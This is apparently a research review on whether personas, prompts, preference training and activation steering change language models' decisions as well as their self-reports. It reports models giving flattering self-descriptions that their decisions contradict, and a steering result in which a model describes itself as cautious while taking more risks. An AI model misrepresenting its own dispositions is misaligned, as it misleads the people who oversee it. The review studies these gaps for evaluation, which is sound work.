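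Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made the questions as specific as they can be. They asked models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer in a given school subject when a user pushed back. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, both newer than any model Kocielnik and colleagues tested. The correlation between the models' predictions and their actual behavior was 0.04 when they were given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions.

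Specific questions therefore helped, but apparently not by drawing on information particular to that model. Answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behavior just as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did slightly better (0.35). Asking a model about itself mainly lowered the amount of harmful behavior it predicted, compared with asking about AI agents in general.

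Neither study used personas, so they can't show whether a persona changes behavior. They do suggest why a well-worded questionnaire might fail to detect such a change. If a model answers from a general idea of how AI assistants behave, a bus driver persona may replace that with a general idea of how bus drivers behave. With or without the persona, the answer could be wrong about what this particular model will do.

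### Consequences for the three views

Skeptics of self-reports no longer have to rely on the Big Five, because answers to more specific questions also fail to predict behavior in most models once the task moves to a new conversation. The persona result also supports their case. In this study, personas made models' self-descriptions more stable without making their character more stable, and the two are easy to confuse.

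The priming results are a problem for skeptics, though. A questionnaire about independence reduced sycophancy from 55% to zero, so text about the model can influence its choices. A persona in the system prompt is also text about the model, and it is present in every conversation. Skeptics therefore need to explain why 13 questions about a strategy change behavior so much if a persona can't. The obvious explanation is that the questions name the strategy, which is close to the third view's claim about wording.

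The view that wording and situation decide the effect gains the most support. The same models gave in to users between 0% and 55% of the time depending on what came before the task, though their sorting of words hardly changed. But its advocates would probably not have predicted that questions about deferring would reduce deference, or that a general personality test would make the models turn over more cards.

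The study is weaker evidence against the view that personas change choices than its conclusions suggest, because it didn't use characters that imply a particular choice. But a developer who gives a model a cautious persona can't confirm that it will act cautiously by asking it, even with precise questions about the task. Asking in the same conversation may produce the caution that the developer hopes to measure.

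## Whether the gap remains on tasks validated with people

If a task doesn't measure a trait in people, a persona's failure to change how a model does the task is weak evidence that the persona didn't affect the trait. Han and colleagues chose tasks that earlier research had linked to personality, but some of those links are doubtful.

For example, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on risk-taking from 579,114 people. People's stated willingness to take risks correlated at about 0.1 or less with their choices in behavioral tasks such as lotteries. Even the tasks correlated with each other at only 0.20.

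Noise explains part of the gap between self-ratings and tasks. Reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, averaged 0.61 for the self-ratings and 0.25 for the tasks. Even if a rating and a task with these reliabilities measured exactly the same thing, their correlation couldn't exceed √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. But reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures agreed, so the ratings and the tasks probably also measure different things.

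*The Personality Illusion* uses a card game called the Columbia Card Task. According to *The assessment of physical risk taking*, people's results on this task are related more to their sensitivity to reward than to impulsivity, if they are related to personality at all. A self-regulated persona might therefore leave the number of cards unchanged because that number depends little on self-regulation.

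This objection also weakens some of the evidence in favor of personas, since much of it comes from economic games. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) cites one study in which a trust game predicted whether people repaid loans, and another in which such games didn't predict small good deeds outside the laboratory.

### Scenarios tested on people first

*ActTraitBench*, published in May 2026, tried to meet the objection by testing every task on people before giving it to a model. It uses the BFI-2, a newer version of the Big Five Inventory that divides each trait into three narrower facets, and has a short scenario for each facet it measures. In the scenario for aesthetic sensitivity, the participant is buying a plain, functional cup for 99 points and can add an "Artistic Upgrade Pack" that doesn't make it work any better. The participant states the most they would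 pay for the upgrade, from 0 to 99 points, and then explains the choice in about 50 words.

The team kept a scenario only if people's responses correlated significantly with their own questionnaire scores for the facet it tested. It rewrote the scenarios that failed and tested them on new participants, for three rounds in all. Eleven scenarios passed, with correlations from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. When the researchers combined the scenarios into the five broad traits, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.56.

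These correlations are respectable next to the 0.1 for risk tasks, but they are probably too high. Most of the scenarios had 94 participants and two had only 47. With 94 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant, so the trust scenario barely passed. The reported correlations come from the same responses used to choose the scenarios, and keeping only the scenarios that pass favors those whose correlations were raised by chance. All the participants also answered in Chinese, so the scenarios may work less well in other languages and cultures.

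A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored each number and explanation together from 1 to 5 on the facet. On a sample of 200 responses, its scores agreed closely with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.905, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the explanation is partly self-description. A model with an art-loving persona could offer very few points for the upgrade but write warmly about beauty, and the judge might raise its score because of the explanation.

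The last step calibrated the judge's scores to people's questionnaire scores. If a raw score of 4 covers the 60th to the 80th percentile of the judge's scores, the calibrated score is the average questionnaire score of the people between those percentiles. This corrects for a judge that scores too high or rarely uses the ends of the scale. It also gives extreme behavior a less extreme score, because even the highest raw score becomes the average of a group of high-scoring people. Self-reports don't go through the judge, and some models' self-reports were almost at the ends of the scale.

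### A gap that rewards bland answers

Each model answered the questionnaire and the scenarios in separate contexts. The researchers then calculated what they call the knowledge–decision gap:

G = average over runs of [(1/5) × Σ (K − D)²],

where K is the self-reported score for a trait, D is the score from the decisions, and the sum covers the five traits. A difference of half a point on every trait gives a G of 0.25, and a difference of one point gives 1. Squaring makes a few large mismatches count for more than many small ones.

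With no persona, the gaps varied widely. The table also shows neuroticism, the trait with some of the largest mismatches.

| Respondent | Gap (G) | Self-reported neuroticism | Neuroticism in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.445 | 2.82 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.189 | 3.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.283 | 2.55 | 3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| GLM-5 | 1.789 | 1.08 | 3.39 |
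| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.834 | 1.89 | 3.56 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.170 | 1.36 | 2.95 |

Qwen3-1.7B has the smallest gap, smaller even than people's, but it rated itself between 3.00 and 3.17 on every trait, and most of its decisions also scored near the middle. A model that always answered 3 and always made middling choices would have a gap of zero without showing any personality. A low G is therefore meaningful only if the model's scores also differ from the midpoint.

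Within the Qwen family, the gap rises with model size from 0.189 to 1.541, though the largest Qwen is also a reasoning model. The researchers conclude that larger models are less consistent, but this doesn't hold in general, because GPT-4o has a smaller gap than people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a gap close to theirs.

The large gaps come mostly from flattering self-reports. GLM-5 describes itself as almost free of anxiety and low mood, while its decisions score a little above the human average. People's average self-reports and decisions, by contrast, differ by no more than 0.18 on any trait, so their gap comes from individual mismatches in both directions that mostly cancel out.

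Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, using looser validation. They turned questionnaire items into realistic requests for advice, and three people checked that each request captured the trait. The 25 models, tested without personas, often rated themselves low on impulsiveness but tended to recommend the impulsive option.

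### Missing a target and not moving

For its persona test, *ActTraitBench* told each model to be high or low on a trait, with a target score of 4 for high and 2 for low. It then measured the absolute distance of the model's self-reports and decisions from the target. Averaged over the high and low personas, decisions were farther from the target than self-reports in 12 of the 14 models, but in five of those 12 the difference was less than 0.06 points.

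The researchers describe this as a failure to act on the persona. But a miss isn't the same as a lack of movement, and the reported misses are enough to work out how much the behavior must have moved. Suppose that a model's decisions score 3 on a trait whatever the persona. They miss the high target by 1 and the low target by 1, for a total of 2. Any other fixed score between 2 and 4 gives the same total, and a fixed score outside that range gives a larger one. A total below 2 is therefore possible only if the behavior moved, and in general

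movement ≥ 2 − (miss with high persona + miss with low persona),

where movement is the score under the high persona minus the score under the low one. The rule also holds for averages over the five traits.

| Model | Measure | Miss, high persona | Miss, low persona | Smallest possible movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Self-report | 0.46 | 0.17 | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Decisions | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
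| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Self-report | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Decisions | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions moved by at least 0.93 of the 2 points requested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by at least 0.88. This lower bound is 0.63 or higher for 12 of the 14 models. The exceptions are MiniMax M2.5 (0.47) and Qwen3-1.7B (0.16), though Qwen3-1.7B's self-reports may have moved just as little (0.12).

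These are minimums, and the true movement would be larger if some decisions overshot their targets. The misses alone therefore don't prove that behavior moved less than self-report, although that is the most natural reading. The minimums do rule out the strongest skeptical claim, that personas leave behavior on these tasks unchanged.

The low personas brought decisions much closer to their target score, though, while the high personas barely did. Without a persona, Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions were 1.36 points from the low target of 2 and 0.75 points from the high target of 4, on average over the five traits. The low personas cut the distance from 2 to 0.34 points, but the high personas left the distance from 4 almost unchanged at 0.73. Either the high personas did very little, or they pushed some traits past 4. The pattern was the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the distance from 2 fell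 from 1.28 to 0.43 and the distance from 4 fell from 0.76 to 0.69.

A score near the target can also mislead, because the model may score just as close without the persona. *ANIMASK* (2026) compares characters in simulated stories with the same model without a persona. The model's default action already fit the persona at about 75% of decision points. Some characters described their personas accurately in interviews but still made the decision the model would have made without a persona. A test of whether personas change behavior needs this comparison, whatever the target.

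### How far would a person move?

The targets of 4 and 2 assume that someone who scores two points higher on the questionnaire should also score two points higher in decisions. Among the people who validated the scenarios, however, questionnaire scores and calibrated decisions had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.56. If the two measures have about the same spread, people who differ by 2 points on the questionnaire differ in their decisions by an average of 2 times the correlation, or about 0.8 to 1.1 points.

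The minimum movements for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fall inside this range. A model that imitated people perfectly would have missed the targets by about half a point on each side, and *ActTraitBench* would count this as a failure to enact the persona. The calculation is rough, because the reported correlations are between ranks and the true ones are probably lower. But if they are lower, we should expect people to move even less, which would make the models look better.

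A developer who wants a cautious assistant may reasonably want the full two points regardless of how people behave, and for that purpose the misses are real shortfalls. But they are poor evidence that models act less consistently with their personalities than people do.

A task validated on people may also not measure the same trait in a model. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites research in which human questionnaires often fail to show the same underlying traits in language models, and for this reason does not score models on the Big Five. A person's offer for the decorated cup may depend on how much they enjoy beautiful things, but a model has no use for the cup, and its offer may depend on its estimate of a sensible price.

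### Realistic questions without obvious cues

A second test on validated material supports a more skeptical conclusion. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, advice columns or forums, each with five possible responses. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each response was to their own thinking. A response counted as expressing a value or trait if these ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with the raters' scores for that value or trait. The team also checked that questionnaire scores predicted the ratings of people whose data hadn't been used to establish the links, a safeguard that *ActTraitBench* lacks.

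The researchers calculated the probability that each model would write each response, rather than having it choose one, and averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for every value. They then gave seven models demographic personas, such as a man, a person over 80 or someone on the political left, and compared the resulting shifts with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey.

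On a 40-item questionnaire about values, the models' shifts matched the direction of the human differences in 62 of 80 comparisons. When the shifts were measured with response probabilities, the directions matched in 40 of 80, the number expected by chance.

The personas did change the probabilities, however. Relative to the spread of each profile, the average shift was 0.37, compared with 0.20 for the differences between human groups. The male persona moved the models away from the real difference for men (a similarity of −0.59, where 1 is the same direction and −1 the opposite), while the female persona moved them toward the real difference for women (0.62). Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so both personas must have moved the models in roughly the same direction. The presence of a persona may therefore have affected the probabilities more than who it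 described.

This is a harder test than *ActTraitBench* in two respects. Being male implies much less about how to answer a request for advice than being "high in agreeableness" does. It is also hard to tell from the responses what they measure. When Song, Choi and colleagues asked models which value or trait an item concerned, their accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.69 to 0.83 for questionnaire items but only 0.09 for the realistic responses. In the cup scenario from *ActTraitBench*, by contrast, the model has to say how much the buyer would pay to "inject artistry" into the cup. Personas may change decisions on *ActTraitBench* partly because its scenarios make the relevant trait easy to spot, as we would expect if wording decides the effect.

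The measure is also limited because the probability of a fixed response doesn't show what a model would write freely. Other scenario tests give stronger evidence that personas change behavior. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that models with personas behaved consistently across repeated runs, and that their trait scores predicted results on separate benchmarks of truthfulness and emotional understanding. This suggests that a persona has a repeatable effect on behavior, though consistency alone doesn't establish that the effect matches the persona's description.

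### Reflecting on the persona before acting

If models know their persona but don't connect it with the decision in front of them, making the connection explicit might help. The *ActTraitBench* team tested this with a prompt that requires the model to answer three questions before it decides:

1. What are my personality traits, and how strong is each?
2. Which of them does this situation involve?
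3. How should I act to stay consistent with them?

The idea comes from research in which people act more in line with their beliefs when they become aware of themselves, for example by sitting in front of a mirror. It also addresses the skeptics' suspicion that models answer without first working out what their persona would do.

Across 13 models, the prompt reduced the average gap from 1.130 to 0.893 (21%). The gap shrank in 12 of them. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest drop, 41%, and accounts for a third of the total reduction. In the small Qwen3-8B, the gap grew by 25%. The researchers suggest that small models can't handle the extra reflection, but one model's result is weak evidence for a size threshold.

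The size of the benefit is uncertain because each model had only one run with the prompt and one without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started this comparison with a gap of 0.904 but averaged 0.505 in the main experiment. DeepSeek-V3.1 started at 1.856 but averaged 0.749. Both differences are larger than the average benefit of 0.237. An improvement in 12 of 13 models is unlikely to be pure chance, but the percentages for individual models aren't very reliable.

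The three questions may not be necessary either. In a follow-up on seven models, a plain reminder of the persona produced most of the same gain, and without Gemini 3.1 Pro the two methods were nearly equal. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning didn't help. This fits *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025), in which such reasoning tended to lower the performance of 17 models on four of six role-playing benchmarks. The reflection prompt therefore probably helps by reminding the model of its persona just before the decision. Leaving the questionnaire answers in the conversation worked even better, cutting the average gap on seven models from 0.890 to 0.419, probably through the priming that Kocielnik and colleagues describe.

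Reminders also help in long conversations, where personas tend to fade. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Over 28 turns, four judge models repeatedly rated 18 symptoms in what the student said, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so by the end the student showed few signs of ADHD.

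The team compared three kinds of reminder over 1,200 conversations. A two-sentence instruction to remember the persona slowed the decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the whole persona slowed it by 35% to 38%. The best method used another model to compare the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start and to write a short, specific correction. It slowed the decline by 87%, though the score still fell to 18.9.

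Specific corrections seem to work much better than general reminders, but the comparison favors them because the model that wrote the corrections saw the student's ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score. It could tell the student exactly which symptoms to show more of. Anyone using this method has to know in advance which behaviors the persona should produce and measure them throughout the conversation.

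## Whether training and activation steering reach behavior that prompts miss

A model may fail to connect a persona prompt with the decision it is making. Preference training and activation steering don't need the model to read a description. Preference training changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while activation steering changes its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Han and colleagues suggested remedies of both kinds after finding that personas hardly changed behavior.

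In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ(β × [log(p⁺/p₀⁺) − log(p⁻/p₀⁻)]).

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, and p₀⁺ and p₀⁻ are the same probabilities before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The quantity falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The trained model needs no persona text, and the change applies in every conversation.

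Activation steering leaves the weights alone. Researchers usually run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as descriptions of bold and cautious people, and subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other. The difference is a direction, v, which they add while the model works on something else:

h′ = h + α × s × v,

where h is the activations at one layer of the model, s is how much they normally vary along v, and α is the dose. A negative α pushes the model the other way.

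### Nine ways to build a risk-taking vector

A steering vector can come from the same words as a persona prompt, or from no words at all. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used this to test whether the gap between self-report and behavior also exists inside the model. They built nine vectors from four kinds of source:

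- **Task instructions:** a command to take risks and flip as many cards as possible, and statements of intention such as following "a gain-seeking strategy".
- **The model's own choices:** 32 versions of the card game, ranked by how many cards the model expected to turn over. The vector is the difference between its activations on the top and bottom halves, just before it answers. Another version used 60 games and a statistical classifier.
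- **Descriptions of a risk-taker:** someone who goes skydiving without hesitation, for example, or someone who seeks thrills. One vector in this group came from the model's own writing as a "risk-seeking and bold" character.
- **Big Five profiles:** high openness and extraversion with low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, the profile of risk-takers in research on people. These descriptions never mention risk.

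The team tested each vector on four small open models, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families. The behavioral tasks were the Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which each pump of a balloon earns money but may burst it and wipe out the winnings. The self-report measures were the Big Five Inventory, scored for the risk-taker's profile, and DOSPERT, which asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky activities.

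The questionnaires and tasks ran separately, so no answer could prime another. Instead of sampling answers, the researchers read the model's probabilities. For the card game, they scored

log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer).

Pushing activations in any direction disturbs a model somewhat, so the team also tried eight random vectors in each model. The table gives the median effect of each kind of vector, measured in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. The team counted only effects above 3.5 standard deviations.

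| Source of the vector | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The vectors from personality descriptions passed the threshold in 31 of 40 comparisons for self-report and in none of 40 for behavior. Raising the dose to as much as eight times the standard didn't help, since their average effect on behavior never exceeded 1.3. At some doses, they made Qwen more cautious in the card game.

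### Why the source matters

Each vector seems to shift results on the test that most resembles its source. The own-choice vectors capture the difference inside the model between being about to name a high number of cards and a low one, so it isn't surprising that adding them raises the number. The personality vectors come from sentences about what someone is like, and questionnaire items are similar sentences.

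The own-choice vectors probably don't represent a taste for risk. The versions of the card game differ in the number of bad cards and in the points at stake, and a sensible player turns over more cards when the odds are better. The vector might therefore raise the model's estimate of the odds rather than its willingness to take risks. Own-choice vectors also kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other task. One built from balloon choices shifted the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03.

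The task instructions appeared to be the exception, since their vectors moved both self-report and behavior, but an instruction to flip many cards also contains the idea of a large quantity. A control vector built from "Always turn over many cards", which doesn't mention risk, shifted behavior in the card game about one and a half times as far as the command to take risks did. After the researchers removed twelve such surface features from the vectors, the task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behavior and the own-choice vectors kept 74%.

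Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the instructions worked mostly through a shortcut. That seems a little harsh, because taking risks in this game means turning over many cards, and the researchers acknowledge that such cues may be part of the intended policy. But the result suggests that the instructions did little to make the models more inclined to take risks in general.

The directions that move behavior and those that move self-report are nearly perpendicular, so one can use them in almost any combination. Combining an own-choice vector with a personality vector, both pointing toward risk, moved self-report and behavior in the same direction in 91% of cases. Reversing the personality vector moved them in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it describe itself as more cautious while it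 took more risks.

### The same texts as prompts

The team also put the text behind each vector into the system prompt. This is the most direct test of whether steering reaches behavior that prompts miss, and for personality descriptions the prompts did better. They compared the change in behavior, b, with the change in self-report, s, using

b / (|b| + |s|),

which is 0.5 when both change equally and 0 when behavior doesn't change. For task instructions, the median was 0.51 with prompts and 0.12 with steering. For personality descriptions, it was 0.15 with prompts and 0.04 with steering.

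A value of 0.15 means that behavior moved about 18% as far as self-report. Although this gap is large, the prompt moved behavior in the intended direction in all 12 combinations of personality text and model. The prompts were also stronger overall, with a median effect 11 times that of steering at the standard dose. Even at eight times that dose, the thrill-seeking vector changed behavior less than a tenth as much as the thrill-seeking prompt did.

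Only the own-choice vectors changed behavior that personality prompts mostly failed to change, and these vectors have no equivalent in words. The evidence comes from single decisions by models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The balloon results are the weaker half of this evidence because the models rarely answered with a bare number, so the scores use only about 4% of the probability that the models gave to possible answers.

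### Vectors for altruism and for liking a task

Steering works better on generosity. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a coworker, under instructions to be altruistic or selfish. They then subtracted the average activations of the selfish answers from those of the altruistic ones. Steering with the difference at a strength of 3 raised the average amount the model gave away in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55 out of $100.

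This vector also came from a described trait, yet it changed choices when the risk descriptions didn't. It may have done so because the dilemmas were choices about helping, which makes the vector closer to one built from decisions. Generosity is also almost the only thing that matters in the Dictator Game, where prompted personas have large effects too.

Steering away from altruism worked poorly, and the strongest negative steering made the model offer more. In a game where the other player had already betrayed the model's trust, steering with a forgiveness vector made the model talk about rebuilding confidence, and a judge model rated its answers as more forgiving. But it sent the other player less money, often around $30, as a careful first step. The forgiveness vector moved the model's stated attitude and its choice in opposite directions without being combined with a second vector.

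Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, built a vector from a much wider range of choices. They repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to do, drawing the tasks from a pool of 6,000. They used these choices to score how much the model favored each task, then found the direction in its activations that best predicted the scores. When they added this direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other's, the chance that the model picked the first task rose to about 99%, and it fell to about 1% when they reversed the signs.

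Persona prompts alone changed which tasks the model favored. An evil persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's (−0.15). The steering vector, though derived only from the assistant's choices, predicted the evil persona's preferences (0.24) better than the assistant's preferences did. Across six personas, steering moved the chance of picking a task from about 5% to 95% on average. It could make the evil persona choose a helpful task, so the vector did more than increase obedience to the persona prompt.

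This vector also changed what the model said about itself. In one illustration, its stated willingness to do tasks went from 0 to 12 on a scale from 1 to 10. The own-choice risk vectors didn't change what the model said about itself, perhaps because they came from a single game. Other models may not respond to steering as strongly as Gemma. On Qwen-3.5-122B, which is several times larger than Gemma, the same kind of vector predicted preferences well but didn't produce a comparable change in choices.

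### Models trained to think or to feel

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared preference training with prompts more directly in *More Than Just Style*, using a benchmark called SPACE. They used DPO to train two variants of each of four small Llama and Qwen models, one for the Thinking type and one for the Feeling type from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. The training data had 12,159 pairs of answers, with one answer in each style, and each variant learned to prefer the answer in its own style.

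The matching prompts told the untrained model to decide "using objective logic and consistency" or "using empathy and personal values". The table gives the percentage of Feeling answers on a 46-item questionnaire.

| Model | Untrained, no prompt | Feeling, trained | Feeling, prompted | Thinking, trained | Thinking, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.0 | 82.6 | 93.5 | 39.1 | 8.7 |
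| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.1 | 54.3 | 87.0 | 30.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8 | 56.5 | 95.7 | 41.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 58.7 | not tested | 39.1 | not tested |

In the three models tested with both methods, prompts separated the two types by an average of 86 percentage points on the questionnaire, and training by 28. The choices Llama 3.2 3B made, however, suggest that training is more effective. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which it made each choice.

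| Choice | Untrained, no prompt | Thinking, trained | Feeling, trained | Thinking, prompted | Feeling, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the machine with fewer past results | 74.3 | 84.2 | 31.3 | 78.6 | 63.3 |
| Picks the lottery with more variable payoffs | 54.5 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| Picks the faster, more expensive route | 31.9 | 32.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Calls an indirect reply unclear | 23.9 | 2.7 | 72.4 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
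| Asks for more information before accepting a film | 21.0 | 5.9 | 74.8 | 10.1 | 5.9 |

The prompts greatly changed many of these choices, but in nearly the same way for both types. With either prompt, the model always took the faster route and chose the more variable lottery less than half as often as before. Something the two prompts share must have mattered more than the type they named. Training, however, separated the types by 53 points for the machines and 70 for the indirect replies.

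These are some of the largest training effects in the study, and the pattern doesn't always hold. In Qwen2.5 7B, training separated the types by 7 points on the machine task and 4 on the indirect replies, while prompts separated them by 14 on both. Neither method changed every decision. Llama 3.1 8B took the faster route every time, whatever its training or prompt.

It is also unclear whether the trained models' choices fit their types. In the machine task, the model sees one past result from machine A and three from machine B, then chooses which machine to play. Neither logic nor empathy obviously favors A, the less familiar machine. The training changed more than writing style, and it hardly affected basic abilities. Accuracy on three standard benchmarks changed by less than 1.2 points in 22 of 24 comparisons. But the training may have taught the models general habits, such as giving definite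 answers, that have little to do with the personality it was meant to instill.

### Giving a trained model the opposite prompt

If training changes a model more deeply than a prompt does, the effect of training should persist when a prompt asks for the opposite type. Liu and colleagues report that it usually does, and their main example is the machine task. The Feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B chose the less familiar machine in 31.3% of cases. With a Thinking prompt, that rose to 66.3%, compared with 78.6% for the untrained model given the same prompt.

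The remaining difference of 12.3 points shows that the training still mattered. But without prompts, the Feeling variant and the untrained model differed by 43 points, so the prompt removed more than two thirds of the difference. The one-sentence instruction moved the trained model's choices by 35 points and the untrained model's by only 4, so its weak effect on the untrained model didn't mean that the model was ignoring it.

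Across all tasks, the researchers classify 102 of 138 comparisons (74%) as "retained". They call an effect retained unless the opposing prompt pushes the trained model past where the untrained model is without a prompt. A problem with this rule is that it also counts a change of zero as retained, which applies to at least 25 of the 102. For example, both Llama models always chose the earlier payment, regardless of training or prompt, so there was no effect to retain.

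The rule can also miss training effects that survive a prompt, because it doesn't account for how the prompt changes an untrained model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feeling training raised the share of more variable lotteries chosen from 48.5% to 69.8%. The Thinking prompt lowered that share to 29.7% in the untrained model and 46.0% in the trained one. Training therefore still raised the share by 16 points under the prompt, compared with 21 points without it. The rule counts this as a reversal because 46.0% is below the untrained model's 48.5% without the prompt. Comparing trained and untrained models under the same prompt would be a better test.

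The questionnaire alone would not have shown most of the effects of training that remained under an opposing prompt. With the Thinking prompt, the Feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B gave Feeling answers to 11% of the items, close to the untrained model's 9% with the same prompt. But it asked for more information about a recommended film in 56% of cases, compared with 10% for the untrained model, and called indirect replies unclear in 33%, compared with 3%.

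### Can training make self-reports informative?

As Kocielnik and colleagues point out, *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models trained to make risky choices can also describe themselves as risk-seeking. The own-choice steering vectors didn't have this effect, so training may create a connection between choices and self-description that is weak or missing in the original model.

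*Looking Inward* (2024) tried to strengthen models' self-knowledge by training them to predict properties of their own behavior in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behavior better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. When the researchers changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed too. A self-report from such a model would be better evidence of its behavior than an ordinary questionnaire score, though the paper leaves more complex situations to future work. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that ordinary assistants don't have this ability to a useful degree.

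### Setting an assistant's character

Companies that train an assistant's character want it to hold in situations the training never covered, but this is hard to achieve. Alignment training often generalizes poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December update from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of the company's models.

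Training against a specific, measurable failure has worked better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods greatly reduced the targeted problems and also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement may have carried over because sycophancy is much easier to define and score than a character.

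A developer who wants a cautious assistant should therefore first decide what the assistant should do differently, such as asking before it deletes a file. Naming this behavior in a prompt takes the least effort, and in the risk study such prompts changed behavior about as much as they changed self-reports. Where prompts fail or users might override them, training on examples of the desired choices can have an effect that partly survives an opposing instruction. Steering is harder to recommend because it requires access to the model's activations, vectors built from personality descriptions had less effect than the same words in a prompt, and risk vectors built from the model's own choices had little effect outside the game they came from.

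Questionnaires can't establish that any of these methods worked. In SPACE, questionnaire results overstated the effect of prompts and didn't show training effects that persisted under an opposing prompt. In the risk study, a vector could increase both the caution a model reported and the risks it took. The developer has to compare the assistant's choices with and without the change, in new conversations and on tasks unlike those used to produce the change. The comparison should also include system prompts that customers are likely to add, since even one sentence can undo much of the training.

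## What follows for simulating people with personas

A developer can decide how an assistant should act and train it accordingly, but simulated choices are useful to researchers only if real people would choose similarly. Simulation appeals to researchers mainly because recruiting a few hundred participants can take months. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) lists uses that range from piloting a study and comparing drafts of a question to replacing human participants altogether.

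Personas supply the variety that a human sample would have. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), agents told to care only about equity chose equal outcomes in dictator games. Those told to care about efficiency chose the largest total payoff, and those told to be self-interested favored themselves.

### From plausible answers to plausible conduct

Researchers often check simulated people against surveys and then use them to predict what real people would do, such as how much they would give or whom they would follow. If a persona affects a model's survey answers and its behavior differently, matching the survey results is weak evidence that the simulation will predict behavior.

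*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested both self-reports and behavior for the same individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and each transcript served as the persona for an AI agent. The people and their agents then answered survey and personality questions and played five economic games. Because people don't always answer the same way twice, the participants repeated everything two weeks later, and the team divided each agent's accuracy by that person's own consistency.

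The interview-based agents scored 0.85 on the attitude survey, 0.80 on the Big Five and 0.66 on the games. Agents with only demographic details scored 0.71 on the survey, so the interviews helped a lot there. In the games, the interviews didn't detectably reduce the agents' errors, so the 0.66 probably reflects the model's general knowledge of people more than the interviews. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the gap on the survey is smaller, with 83% for the interview-based agents and 74% for those with only demographic details.

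The agents also took part in five psychology experiments. The human participants reproduced the original finding in four, and so did the agents. The two groups' effect sizes correlated at 0.98, but the agents' effects were larger in every experiment, in one case 2.97 standard deviations compared with the humans' 0.33. Without one experiment that had a huge effect, the correlation falls to about 0.75.

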